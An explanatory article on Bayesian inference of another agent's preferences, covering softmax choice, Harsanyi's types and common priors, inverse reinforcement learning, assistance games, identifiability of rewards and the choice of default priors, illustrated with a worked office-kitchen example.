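# Modelling uncertainty about another agent's goals with distributions over preferences

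## What it means to hold a distribution over another agent's preferences

A distribution over another agent's preferences assigns a probability to each set of preferences that agent might have. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use such distributions when someone has to predict, help or compete with an agent whose preferences are hidden, such as a firm setting prices against a rival with unknown costs or a robot fetching things for a person. The agent that holds the distribution is the observer, and the agent it describes is the observed agent. The observer starts with some probabilities, revises them as the observed agent acts, and takes all the possible preferences and their probabilities into account when choosing what to do.

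A helper watches a colleague walk into an office kitchen. The colleague may want tea, soup or salad, and can go first to the kettle or to the fridge. Going to the kettle is worth 2 to the colleague if they want tea, 1 if they want soup and 0 if they want salad. Going to the fridge is worth 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Both are worth 1 for soup because it can come from a packet and hot water or from yesterday's pot in the fridge. The colleague goes to the kettle, and the helper wants to know how likely it now is that the colleague wants tea.

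A preference function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Economists call it a utility function, and researchers who study sequential tasks call it a reward function when it scores the steps of the task. The simplest preference function is a goal, such as "wants tea", which scores only whether a certain state or event comes about. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 measure how well an action serves that goal, so they depend on the layout of the kitchen as well as on the colleague's tastes.

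The hypothesis set consists of the preference functions to which the observer assigns nonzero probability, and here it has three members. If the colleague has come to wash a cup, the helper will never infer this, however long it watches, because that goal starts with probability zero and updating only multiplies that probability.

### One update in full

The prior is the helper's distribution before the colleague moves. Suppose it is uniform, a common but criticized default, so each goal has probability one third. The likelihood of a goal is the probability that the colleague would go to the kettle if that were the true goal. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the helper's distribution after seeing the move.

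To calculate the likelihoods, the helper needs a model of how preferences lead to actions. If the helper assumed that the colleague always takes the best action, a single stray step towards the fridge would permanently rule out tea. The usual solution is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(beta × the action's value). Beta measures how reliably the agent picks its best action. At beta = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as beta grows it becomes nearly certain to choose the best action.

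With beta = 1, a colleague who wants tea goes to the kettle with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881. A colleague who wants soup values both places equally and goes to the kettle with probability 0.5. A colleague who wants salad goes to the kettle with probability 1 / 8.389 = 0.119.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of going to the kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
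| Tea | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.587 |
| Soup | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Salad | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.079 |

The products sum to 0.5, which is the probability the helper assigned to the colleague choosing the kettle before the colleague moved. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column. A goal gains probability when the observed action was more likely under that goal than on average across the set. For soup, the action was exactly as likely as the average, so its probability is unchanged. Salad is now one-seventh as likely as tea but still possible.

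If the colleague faces the same choice again with the same goal, the helper can also predict the chance of another trip to the kettle by averaging the three likelihoods, weighted by the posterior. That chance is 0.693, up from 0.5.

The posterior depends on beta as much as on the prior. A helper who thinks the colleague is very reliable, with beta = 3, gets likelihoods of 0.998, 0.5 and 0.002 from the same walk, and assigns a final probability of 0.665 to tea and almost none to salad. The sum is short with three goals, but large hypothesis sets call for sampling methods.

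### Three different things under one name

The 0.587 for tea in the table describes the helper's information about the colleague. The colleague wants one thing and presumably knows what it is. A second helper who was out of the room would rightly still give tea a probability of one third.

Variation in a population is different from uncertainty about one person's preferences. A survey may find that a third of the office wants tea at four o'clock. That is a fact about many people, and it would stay true if the helper knew exactly what each of them wanted. The survey figure is a sensible prior for a colleague the helper knows nothing else about, which is why writers often conflate the two. The economist John Harsanyi, whose work on games supplied much of the vocabulary, was careful about the difference. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (1967),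 he defined a player's subjective probabilities through the player's own choices and objective probabilities through long-run frequencies. He added that it is often convenient to treat a subjective probability as a personal estimate of the objective one.

Randomness in the agent's own choices is a separate source of uncertainty. If a colleague who wants soup goes to the kettle half the time, learning that soup is the goal doesn't make the colleague's choices any less random. Game theorists have long disagreed about how to interpret mixed strategies, in which a player picks actions with set probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), some think the player really randomises, while others think the probabilities express an opponent's uncertainty about what the player will do. It is similarly unclear whether the softmax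 rule describes real randomness or the helper's ignorance. The colleague may be indecisive, or may have a good reason for each detour that the helper cannot see.

Certainty about an agent's preferences and a distribution over them can give the same first prediction but different later ones. Suppose one colleague certainly wants soup, and another comes from an office where half the staff always want tea and the other half always want salad. For each colleague, the chance that the first trip is to the kettle is 0.5. After one such trip, the chance of a second is still 0.5 for the soup lover, but 0.79 for the other colleague, because the first trip is evidence of a lasting taste for tea. If the staff of that office instead chose between tea and salad by coin toss each time, the chance would remain 0.5, even though "half tea, half salad" describes both cases. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised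 Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) draws this distinction in its model of an agent interacting with strangers. It calls the distribution pure when each player keeps one type of behaviour throughout, and mixed when players may be randomly assigned new types during play.

### Where the idea comes from

Game theory before the late 1960s dealt almost entirely with players who know one another's payoffs. Harsanyi attributed this to an infinite regress. In his example, two firms, A and B, compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. A's price depends on what A believes about B's payoffs, what A thinks B believes about A's payoffs, what A thinks B thinks A believes about B's payoffs, and so on. If each belief is a probability distribution, every level after the first is a distribution over the distributions in the level before it.

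Harsanyi modelled each player's private information as a type, which includes everything private to the player that matters to the game. A firm's type covers its costs, its finances and what it knows about its rival. Before play begins, an imaginary lottery draws a type for every player from a joint distribution that all of them know. Each player sees only its own type and works out the probabilities of the others' types from the joint distribution. Because the lottery is part of the rules, the players now know the rules and are uncertain only about the parts of the draw they haven't seen, which game theory could already treat as a hidden move. Harsanyi also described the lottery more concretely, as picking the players themselves from populations that contain every type, so that the players' probabilities match the proportions in the populations.

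Harsanyi's players use a distribution over payoffs to decide what to do, whereas in research on inference from behaviour, an observer infers the distribution from what someone did. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from an expert's behaviour, given how the expert's actions change the world. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

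In the psychologists' version, called inverse planning, the observer asks which goals would have led a roughly rational planner to the observed actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested this as an account of how people infer one another's goals. In the first experiment, sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. They rated two goals about equally while the path suited both about equally well, and differently once the dot took a step that suited only one. When the wall in the maze had a gap and the dot walked round it anyway, people gave a lower rating to the goal that the dot could have reached more directly through the gap. A model using Bayes' rule and softmax choice closely matched these ratings, which is some evidence that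 the kitchen calculation resembles what people do without thinking. However, the mazes were very simple, and the experimenters told people in advance what the possible goals were.

In an assistance game, a helper is rewarded according to a person's preference function, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses such games to describe a robot that must learn its objective from what a person does. The helper's distribution over the person's preferences is therefore also a distribution over its own objective. Against an opponent, preferences matter only as a guide to behaviour. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, say that in a game played once, a player can average out every opinion except the one about what the opponent will do. A helper cannot average out preferences, because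 people who behave identically may want different things. For example, a colleague who wants green tea and one who wants black tea make the same trip to the kettle. A rival for the kettle could treat them the same way, but a helper has to bring each the right tea.

### The common prior assumption

Harsanyi's lottery requires the strong assumption that every player starts from the same joint distribution. Each player's belief about the others is then that distribution conditioned on the player's own type. Game theorists call this the common prior assumption, and they call beliefs that satisfy it consistent. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, notes that under this assumption players' beliefs can differ only because of different information, not because of different models of the world.

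Two helpers with a common prior can assign different probabilities to a colleague wanting tea if they have seen different things. One who saw the colleague go to the kettle might say 0.587, while one who saw nothing says 0.333. But if neither has seen anything, a common prior rules out one of them saying 0.6 simply because she assumes office workers drink tea, while the other stays at 0.333. Two people with a common prior also cannot knowingly disagree about the odds or bet against each other for gain, though people often do both. If it is common knowledge that both accept a bet, one of them must expect to lose, and would decline.

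Two players can lack a common prior even if their beliefs differ only in how widely they think the other's type may vary. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, give an example in which the players' types, t1 and t2, are numbers. Each player believes that the other's type follows a normal distribution centred on r times the player's own type, with r between 0 and 1. The variance is v1 in player 1's belief and v2 in player 2's. If both beliefs came from one joint distribution, the difference between the logarithms of their densities would split into a part that depends only on t1 and a part that depends only on t2. But the difference contains the term r(1/v2 − 1/v1) × t1 × t2, which cannot be split this way and vanishes only when v1 = v2. The players therefore have no common prior if their variances differ.

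Harsanyi knew that a common prior was a strong assumption. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he treated inconsistent games, in which the players' beliefs cannot be derived from a common prior, as a separate case, and argued for consistent models unless there is some special reason against them. Albrecht and colleagues report, on the word of the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that the early controversy was about whether players could be assumed to know the true distribution of types in advance. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asked why economists who readily accept personal utilities will not, in practice, accept personal probabilities. A common prior keeps the mathematics manageable, but Kojevnikov and Song prove that equilibria exist without one in a broad class of games, under a condition on beliefs that always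 holds when the number of types is finite.

A single observer does not need to settle this dispute, because consistency is a relation between the beliefs of several players and the helper in the kitchen has only one distribution. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, build a method for conflicts on this basis. The analyst takes the side of one agent, assigns that agent's own probabilities to whatever is unknown about the opponent, derives a distribution over the opponent's actions, and picks the best reply.

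In the running example, Daphne bids against Apollo for a rare book. She thinks the book is worth between $140 and $200 to him, most likely $170, and expects him to bid 90 per cent of that value. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely $153, and chooses her own bid by weighing the profit from winning against the chance of winning. She can make this calculation even though Apollo may think her estimates absurd, but if he is right, she will bid badly.

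Even a single observer may not know how the other agent makes decisions. Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty and separate it from uncertainty about the opponent's utilities, beliefs and resources. The kitchen helper has a distribution over tea, soup and salad, but it assumes the softmax rule with beta = 1 and so leaves out concept uncertainty.

The regress can also return. If Apollo bases his bid on what he expects Daphne to do, she needs to model how he models her, and each further level adds quantities for her to estimate. She can stop at whatever depth she thinks Apollo stops, and Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond two levels. The regress doesn't arise with the colleague who walks to the kettle without thinking about the helper. The problem is harder when the observed agent acts in order to be understood. Hadfield-Menell studied a person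 who is still learning which of several options is best, with a helper that acts on the person's choices. If the person uses those choices purely as signals, the pair can learn as well as possible, but if the helper interprets them using a different code, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

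## Choosing the set of possible preferences

The kitchen calculation started from a given list of three goals. The helper's designer has to choose that list, or describe what the colleague might want in some other way. Updating can never add a missing goal, which is a reason to make the set large. But many goals in a very large set will fit whatever the colleague does, so the helper learns less from watching.

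### Lists, features and free rewards

A finite list of goals is the simplest choice. The helper can calculate every probability exactly, and a person can read the list and notice what is missing. Each goal can also stand for a family of preference functions. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), modelled how people judge the goals of figures moving through a maze. They noted that a drinking fountain is useful only to a person next to it, whereas a flower also gives pleasure from a distance. They therefore let an object's reward cover one square, a room or the whole maze, and be weak or strong. The probability of the goal "flower" is the sum of the probabilities of all these versions.

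Another option is to score outcomes by known features and leave only the weights uncertain. In the kitchen, let w be the weight the colleague puts on having something hot, from 0 to 1, so that the kettle is worth 2w and the fridge 2(1 − w). Wanting tea is then w = 1, wanting soup is w = 0.5 and wanting salad is w = 0, and the set also includes every preference in between. The helper can use what it learns about w to predict choices between dishes it has never seen the colleague eat. But if the colleague really cares about caffeine, no value of w will capture that. Some features, such as whether an action is helpful, are also hard to define. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that judging helpfulness requires first estimating what the other person is trying to do.

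A designer who does not want to guess the features can give every state, or every pair of state and action, its own unknown reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for simulated agents. In games with 512 states and 5 actions, each agent has 2,560 unknown rewards. If an agent's behaviour gives no information about a state's reward, the posterior for that reward is the same as the prior.

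Even a model that can assign any reward to each state cannot represent every preference. If rewards are added up step by step, they cannot express a preference for keeping a promise unless the state description records the promise. A utility function over whole histories can express it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that such functions are too flexible to learn without further restrictions. For example, if a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function that fits values apples more than oranges. Another assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to all others. Both fit the purchases perfectly, but the second doesn't help predict what the shopper will buy tomorrow.

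### Goals in ordinary language

A shopping assistant's customers may want a gluten-free cake, food for a Super Bowl party or supplies for a café, and no designer could list every goal in advance. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) use a list of possible goals that can change during the conversation. Each goal is written as a sentence, such as "I want cocoa". After each reply from the user, the program takes each goal, prompts a language model to play a person who has it, and calculates how probable the user's words would be. It uses that probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

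The list also has an "unspecified" entry, for which the language model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the user asks for "something refreshing", this entry fits the request better than cocoa or noodles, and the program then prompts the language model for new goals. The program also removes goals that have ranked last for several rounds and any that the language model classifies as irrelevant or unsafe.

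Ma and colleagues first tested the inference step alone, on multiple-choice questions with twenty candidate goals: four wordings of each of five answers. The top-ranked goal matched the right answer 94.4 per cent of the time, or 93.2 per cent with the unspecified entry included. They then tested the whole system on grocery shopping and simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the user. The full system did better than a version that kept a list of goals but used a language model to pick the most likely one. Language-model graders also preferred it for shopping to a version that kept no goals and worked from the transcript, but found no significant difference between the two for the household tasks. Human raters found no significant difference between those two versions on either task.

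A follow-up paper by Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, extends the assistance game to fit this approach. The person has a set of goals that can grow or shrink, and the reward is the number of active goals satisfied. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12" and add "no dairy" after a question. In the main version of the new system, a language model compares candidate sets of goals in pairs, and the program estimates a win rate for each set. These win rates rank the candidates, but they are not posterior probabilities and need not sum to 1, so a helper cannot directly use them to average over goals.

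In a test on thirty questions, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time it was among the candidates, while direct prompting found it in 56 to 63 per cent of cases. When a language model had to generate the candidates, pairwise comparison scored 33 per cent and the other methods scored between 27 and 37 per cent. Better ranking helped little when the candidates might not include the right answer.

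On full shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat the versions that did not track goals, at a slightly higher cost. Language models again played the users and did most of the grading, though their scores agreed closely with human ratings on small samples. A person can also read the list of goals and see why the assistant acted as it did.

### Concern for others

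The colleague may be going to the kettle for somebody else. Concern for another person comes in degrees and can be negative, so adding "help the friend" to the helper's list would not fully represent it. Ullman and colleagues represented it with a number. In their model, a social agent's reward is this number times the other agent's expected reward, minus a penalty for the social agent's own movements. The number is positive for helping and negative for hindering. This definition covers actions as different as pushing someone towards a flower, moving a boulder out of their path and stepping aside.

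In a test of the model, twenty adults watched clips of a large and a small figure in a maze and judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.86 with their judgments for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model based on visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66, though it did slightly better on the flower and the tree. In one scene, the large figure pushed the small one a step towards a flower that the small one had almost reached. People saw this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not strong evidence, because the large figure could have saved itself the effort.

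Villin and Dimitrakakis combine a similar number, λ, with an intrinsic reward that can be set freely for every state and action. Each agent's total reward is its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. A selfish agent has λ = 0, an agent with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and an agent with a negative λ gains from their losses.

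Altruism and personal taste can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a friend who wants tea will share whatever the colleague makes. If the colleague wants soup and has λ = 1, the kettle is worth 1 + 2 = 3 and the fridge 1 + 0 = 1. The difference is 2, the same as for a selfish colleague who wants tea, so with beta = 1 each goes to the kettle with probability 0.881. If the friend wants salad instead, the altruist's probability of going to the kettle falls to 0.119, while the selfish tea drinker's stays at 0.881.

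Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that changing an agent's companions in this way works more generally. Suppose each agent acts in two groups, and the other members change the consequences of its actions in sufficiently different ways. Then an observer who knows beta and has unlimited data can recover every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. In simulated three-player games, their best method estimated λ with an error of 0.024 after seeing four different groups and 0.352 after seeing only one, where random guessing would give 1. Another method, which assumes that the agents play an exact equilibrium, depended much less on seeing several groups, with errors of 0.040 after four groups and 0.059 after one.

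Confusing an agent's own tastes with its altruism can make a helper harmful. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build a partner with any chosen level of altruism. A more altruistic partner made the other cook better off under their method, but under a rival method that learned from a single pair of cooks, raising the intended altruism did not help the other cook and sometimes did harm. Their model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and care equally about everyone, so it would not fit someone who helps only friends.

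### Preference functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some preference functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell them apart even with unlimited data. If both the kettle and the fridge become worth 5 more, the difference between them stays the same, and so do the softmax probabilities. Multiplying every value by the same positive number keeps the actions in the same order, so a colleague who always picks the best one behaves as before. It does change softmax behaviour, but dividing beta by the same number cancels the effect, because the formula uses only the product of beta and the value. A colleague with values of 2 and 0 and beta = 1 behaves exactly like one with values of 20 and 0 and beta = 0.1.

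Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for final states, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose being at the kettle has potential 5, every other state has potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Walking to the kettle then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5, so the two cancel. Along any path, the discounted additions sum to minus the potential of the starting state, which the colleague cannot change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

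Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of an agent's reward function remains unknown when the agent follows a version of the softmax rule. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply only k − 1 independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined. With 100 states and 4 actions, an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly has 300 constraints on 400 numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever long-run value the observer assigns to each state, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour.

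An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less about its preferences. A reward of zero everywhere would explain anything it does, because every action would be equally good. If the agent instead follows the softmax rule, how often it makes a mistake shows how much worse it considers that mistake than the best action.

Cao and colleagues also show that an observer can recover the rewards up to an added constant if it sees the same agent acting under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For example, a reward function that fits behaviour in one kitchen may predict the wrong behaviour after someone moves the fridge, and the observer can then reject it. The proof assumes that the observer knows beta, which determines how noisy the agent's choices are. Without knowing beta, the observer can't recover the scale of the rewards either.

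### Why scale matters to a helper

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al. (2022) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, the helper can find the colleague's best route to a known goal without knowing the reward function's scale, but needs the scale to average over different goals.

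Suppose the colleague is equally likely to want tea or salad, and the helper can either boil water or fetch vegetables. Boiling water is worth 10 if the colleague wants tea and −2 if they want salad. Fetching vegetables is worth −2 if they want tea and 10 if they want salad. The last two columns show what happens if the salad values are ten times as large.

| Helper's action | Value if tea | Value if salad | Average | Salad value × 10 | New average |
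|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water | 10 | −2 | 4 | −20 | −5 |
| Fetch vegetables | −2 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 49 |

The helper goes from having no preference to strongly favouring vegetables. But a colleague who wants salad ranks the two actions in the same order on either scale, and if beta is unknown, the helper cannot tell which scale is right even from the colleague's mistakes. Added constants and shaping do not cause this problem. Adding 100 to both salad values raises both averages by 50, and shaping changes the value of every plan from the same starting point by the same amount.

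The helper has to compare how much the colleague would care about salad, if salad were the goal, with how much they would care about tea, if tea were. Economists have long argued over whether such comparisons between people make sense, and the helper faces the same difficulty in comparing two hypotheses about one person.

In practice, researchers set the scale by convention. The simplest convention, used in Ma and colleagues' follow-up paper, scores a goal 1 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise. This gives "no dairy" the same weight as a favourite brand, even if the user has an allergy. Villin and Dimitrakakis keep intrinsic rewards between 0 and 1 in their experiments and give beta its own prior. Using the same range for every hypothesis limits how far any one of them can dominate the average, but it also builds in an assumption about how strongly people can want things.

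Ullman and colleagues instead set the cost of a step at 1 and beta at 2, and let the strength of each goal vary. This measures rewards in units of effort. In the kitchen, the set could include both a mild and a strong desire for salad, and the helper could tell them apart by how far the colleague would walk to get a salad. The method works if a step takes the colleague the same effort whatever the goal, and if beta is right. If beta is set too low, the helper will mistake a careful person for one with strong desires.

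### Whether people have complete preferences

Using any of these sets means assuming that the colleague has a preference function and the helper doesn't know which one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have no complete preference function. Such a function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. But someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If the options were tied, adding a small sum of money to one would make it better, but the money might not settle this choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

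They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation. Two colleagues may both choose salad, one because it is healthy and the other because it is cheap. Their choices would differ if the price went up, but the helper could not learn this from a record of past choices at the old price.

Spreading probability over complete preference functions still assumes that the colleague has a definite preference. A helper that gives tea and salad a probability of one half each assumes that further observation could reveal which one the colleague prefers. If the colleague has no such preference, the helper may misinterpret their choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a person who must pick between incomparable options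 can look irrational, because they may choose differently on different days. A helper using the softmax rule would conclude that beta was low, although the colleague had made no mistake.

Benavoli and colleagues instead treat each hypothesis as several utility functions that the person holds at once, and they allow the person to keep more than one option. In one version, the person keeps any option that scores highest on at least one function. For example, if one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on two functions and another scores 9.1 and 8.88, the person keeps both. The person rejects a third option that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because both of the others score higher on each function. From 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovered the shape of both functions, but only up to changes that preserve each function's order, so the scale remains unknown here too.

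Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ways to represent incomplete or context-dependent preferences. A utility function can assign a range instead of a single number, and a conditional preference network can record that someone prefers tea to salad on cold days but salad to tea on hot ones. A helper could assign probabilities to these structures too. The objection therefore applies to sets that contain only complete, context-free preference functions, not to distributions over preferences in general.

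Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem. The helper must still choose one action, so it has to weigh the objectives implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. That is true, but the delay can be useful. A helper that knows the colleague cannot rank two options can ask about that pair, while one that has combined the objectives into a single score has no record of the conflict. Spizzirri replies that asking a person about every decision does not scale. This is a serious difficulty for a system that makes thousands of decisions, but a minor one for a helper in an office kitchen.

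More complex hypotheses about preferences also require more detailed evidence to tell apart. A colleague who alternates between tea and salad may find them incomparable, may be responding to the weather, or may just choose carelessly. To distinguish these explanations, the helper would have to record the weather, or let the colleague answer "either" instead of making them pick one.

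## Uniform and other default priors

The kitchen helper gave tea, soup and salad a probability of one third each because it knew nothing about the colleague. It was following the principle of indifference, under which an observer with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all equal probability. For a list of goals or a number in a known range, the principle produces a uniform prior.

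A uniform prior is attractive because it keeps the observer's own opinions about what people want out of the calculation. It is also convenient, because it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the observer only has to rescale the likelihoods. This helps most when the hypotheses are reward functions over many states and the observer has to estimate the posterior by sampling. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior, the number of steps their sampling method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Their proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows, which, with beta fixed, also limits how far the evidence can move the posterior.

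People also defend the uniform prior by saying it hardly matters, because the evidence will soon outweigh it. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, suggest that this belief may explain why AI researchers so often use uniform priors and so rarely study the alternatives.

Uniform priors are still in use. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a robot that cooks alongside a person and has to work out which dish the person is making. The robot starts by assuming that every dish is equally likely, and it gives equal weight to several ways of making each dish, such as different orders for the ingredients of an omelette. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman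 infer a person's preferences and biases together from choices such as where the person stops to eat. They put a separate uniform prior, on a bounded interval, on every unknown quantity.

### The answer depends on the description

Suppose the designer of the kitchen helper replaces "soup" with tomato, lentil and miso soup. The list now has five goals, each with probability 1/5. The total probability of soup has risen from 1/3 to 3/5, although nobody has learned anything about the colleague. The posterior after one trip to the kettle also changes.

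| Goal | Prior, three goals | After the kettle | Prior, five goals | After the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.333 | 0.587 | 0.2 | 0.352 |
| Soup, all kinds | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Salad | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.2 | 0.048 |

The helper should bet on tea with the short list but on soup with the long one. The designer could remove this discrepancy by dividing soup's original one-third probability among the three soups, but that means deciding that tea, soup and salad are the right options to treat as equally likely, and the principle of indifference doesn't help with that decision.

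A cooking robot with a uniform prior over dishes gives pancakes more probability if its programmer enters them as two dishes, with and without blueberries, instead of one. Giving equal weight to each way of making a dish causes a further problem. If two of three stored omelette recipes begin with the eggs, the robot expects a person making an omelette to start with the eggs with probability 2/3. Storing another egg-first recipe raises this to 3/4. The robot uses this probability as a likelihood when it updates its beliefs about what the person is making, so further observations will not necessarily correct it.

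Uniform priors over a continuous range raise a similar problem. In the version of the kitchen with a continuous preference, w is the weight the colleague puts on having something hot, and a uniform prior on w between 0 and 1 gives a probability of 0.5 that w is above 0.5. The designer could instead describe the colleague by an exchange rate, w/(1 − w), which is how much the colleague values hot food relative to cold. The rate is above 1 exactly when w is above 0.5, but a uniform prior on the rate between 0 and 10 gives a probability of 0.9 that it is above 1. Before the colleague has moved, a helper with this prior expects a trip to the kettle with probability 0.73, whereas a helper with a uniform prior on w expects one with probability 0.5. If the designer had put the same uniform prior on the exchange rate of cold food for hot, it would have given a probability of 0.9 that the colleague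 prefers cold food.

The difficulty can arise in any model with uniform priors on bounded intervals. In Evans and colleagues' model, a person multiplies the value of something t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), and k is one of the unknowns. A uniform prior on k from 0 to 4 would give a probability of 3/4 that the person values something one step away at less than half its immediate value. A uniform prior on the one-step multiplier, over the matching range from 0.2 to 1, would make that probability 3/8. Neither k nor the multiplier is obviously the more natural choice for a uniform prior.

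### Maximum entropy and invariance

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to justify default priors more rigorously with the principle of maximum entropy. It says that the observer should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what the observer knows. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and equals minus the sum of p × log p over all the possibilities. For example, if the helper knows only that tea has a probability of 0.5, the principle gives soup and salad 0.25 each, because the helper has no information that favours one over the other. Ramachandran and Amir appeal to the same principle when they treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution.

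When the observer knows nothing, the highest-entropy distribution over a list of options is uniform, so splitting soup into several options still changes its total probability. If tea has probability 0.5 and there are three soups, each soup and the salad get 0.125, so soup gets 0.375 in total rather than the 0.25 it would get as a single option. For continuous quantities, entropy also depends on the choice of scale. Maximising it gives a uniform prior on whichever quantity the designer works with, such as w or the exchange rate.

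In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes argued that an observer should choose a prior that stays the same under any change of description that leaves the problem the same. Suppose the exchange rate compares a portion of hot food with a portion of cold, and the helper has no idea how big the portions are. Halving the hot portions would halve the rate but leave the helper just as ignorant. Its prior should therefore give the range from 1 to 2 the same probability as the range from 2 to 4. The prior with this property is uniform on the logarithm of the rate. If the rate lies between 1/10 and 10, this prior gives a probability of 0.5 that the rate of hot food for cold is above 1, and the same probability that the rate of cold for hot is above 1. A prior uniform on either rate itself would give about 0.9 for that rate.

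The observer still has to choose the limits, because without any the total probability would be infinite. With limits of 1/10 and 10, the probability that w lies between 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.48. With limits of 1/1,000 and 1,000, it falls to 0.16. The observer must also judge which changes leave the problem the same. For example, swapping "hot" and "cold" changes the problem for someone who knows that it is January and the office is unheated. Albrecht and colleagues note that statisticians have long debated whether a prior can express complete uncertainty at all.

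### Priors that assume something

The alternative is to state explicitly what kind of preferences the observer expects. Ramachandran and Amir compare four priors for the reward of a single state, where Rmax is the largest reward they allow.

| Prior | Shape | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Flat between −Rmax and Rmax | Every reward in the range is equally plausible, and none lies outside it |
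| Gaussian | Bell curve centred on zero | Most states matter little, and very large rewards are extremely rare |
| Laplacian | Sharp peak at zero, with longer tails | Most states hardly matter, but a few may matter a great deal |
| Beta | High at both ends of the range | States are mostly either worthless or close to the best possible |

If a Gaussian and a Laplacian prior have the same standard deviation, a reward more than four standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian and about 1 in 290 under the Laplacian. An observer with the Gaussian prior therefore needs much more evidence to accept that another agent has a strong preference, such as a colleague's willingness to cross town for a particular tea.

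Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta prior for planning problems, in which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. But the formula they give is symmetric. About 20 per cent of the probability lies in the lowest tenth of the reward range and another 20 per cent in the highest tenth, so a state is as likely to have a high reward as a low one. An asymmetric Beta distribution would fit their description better.

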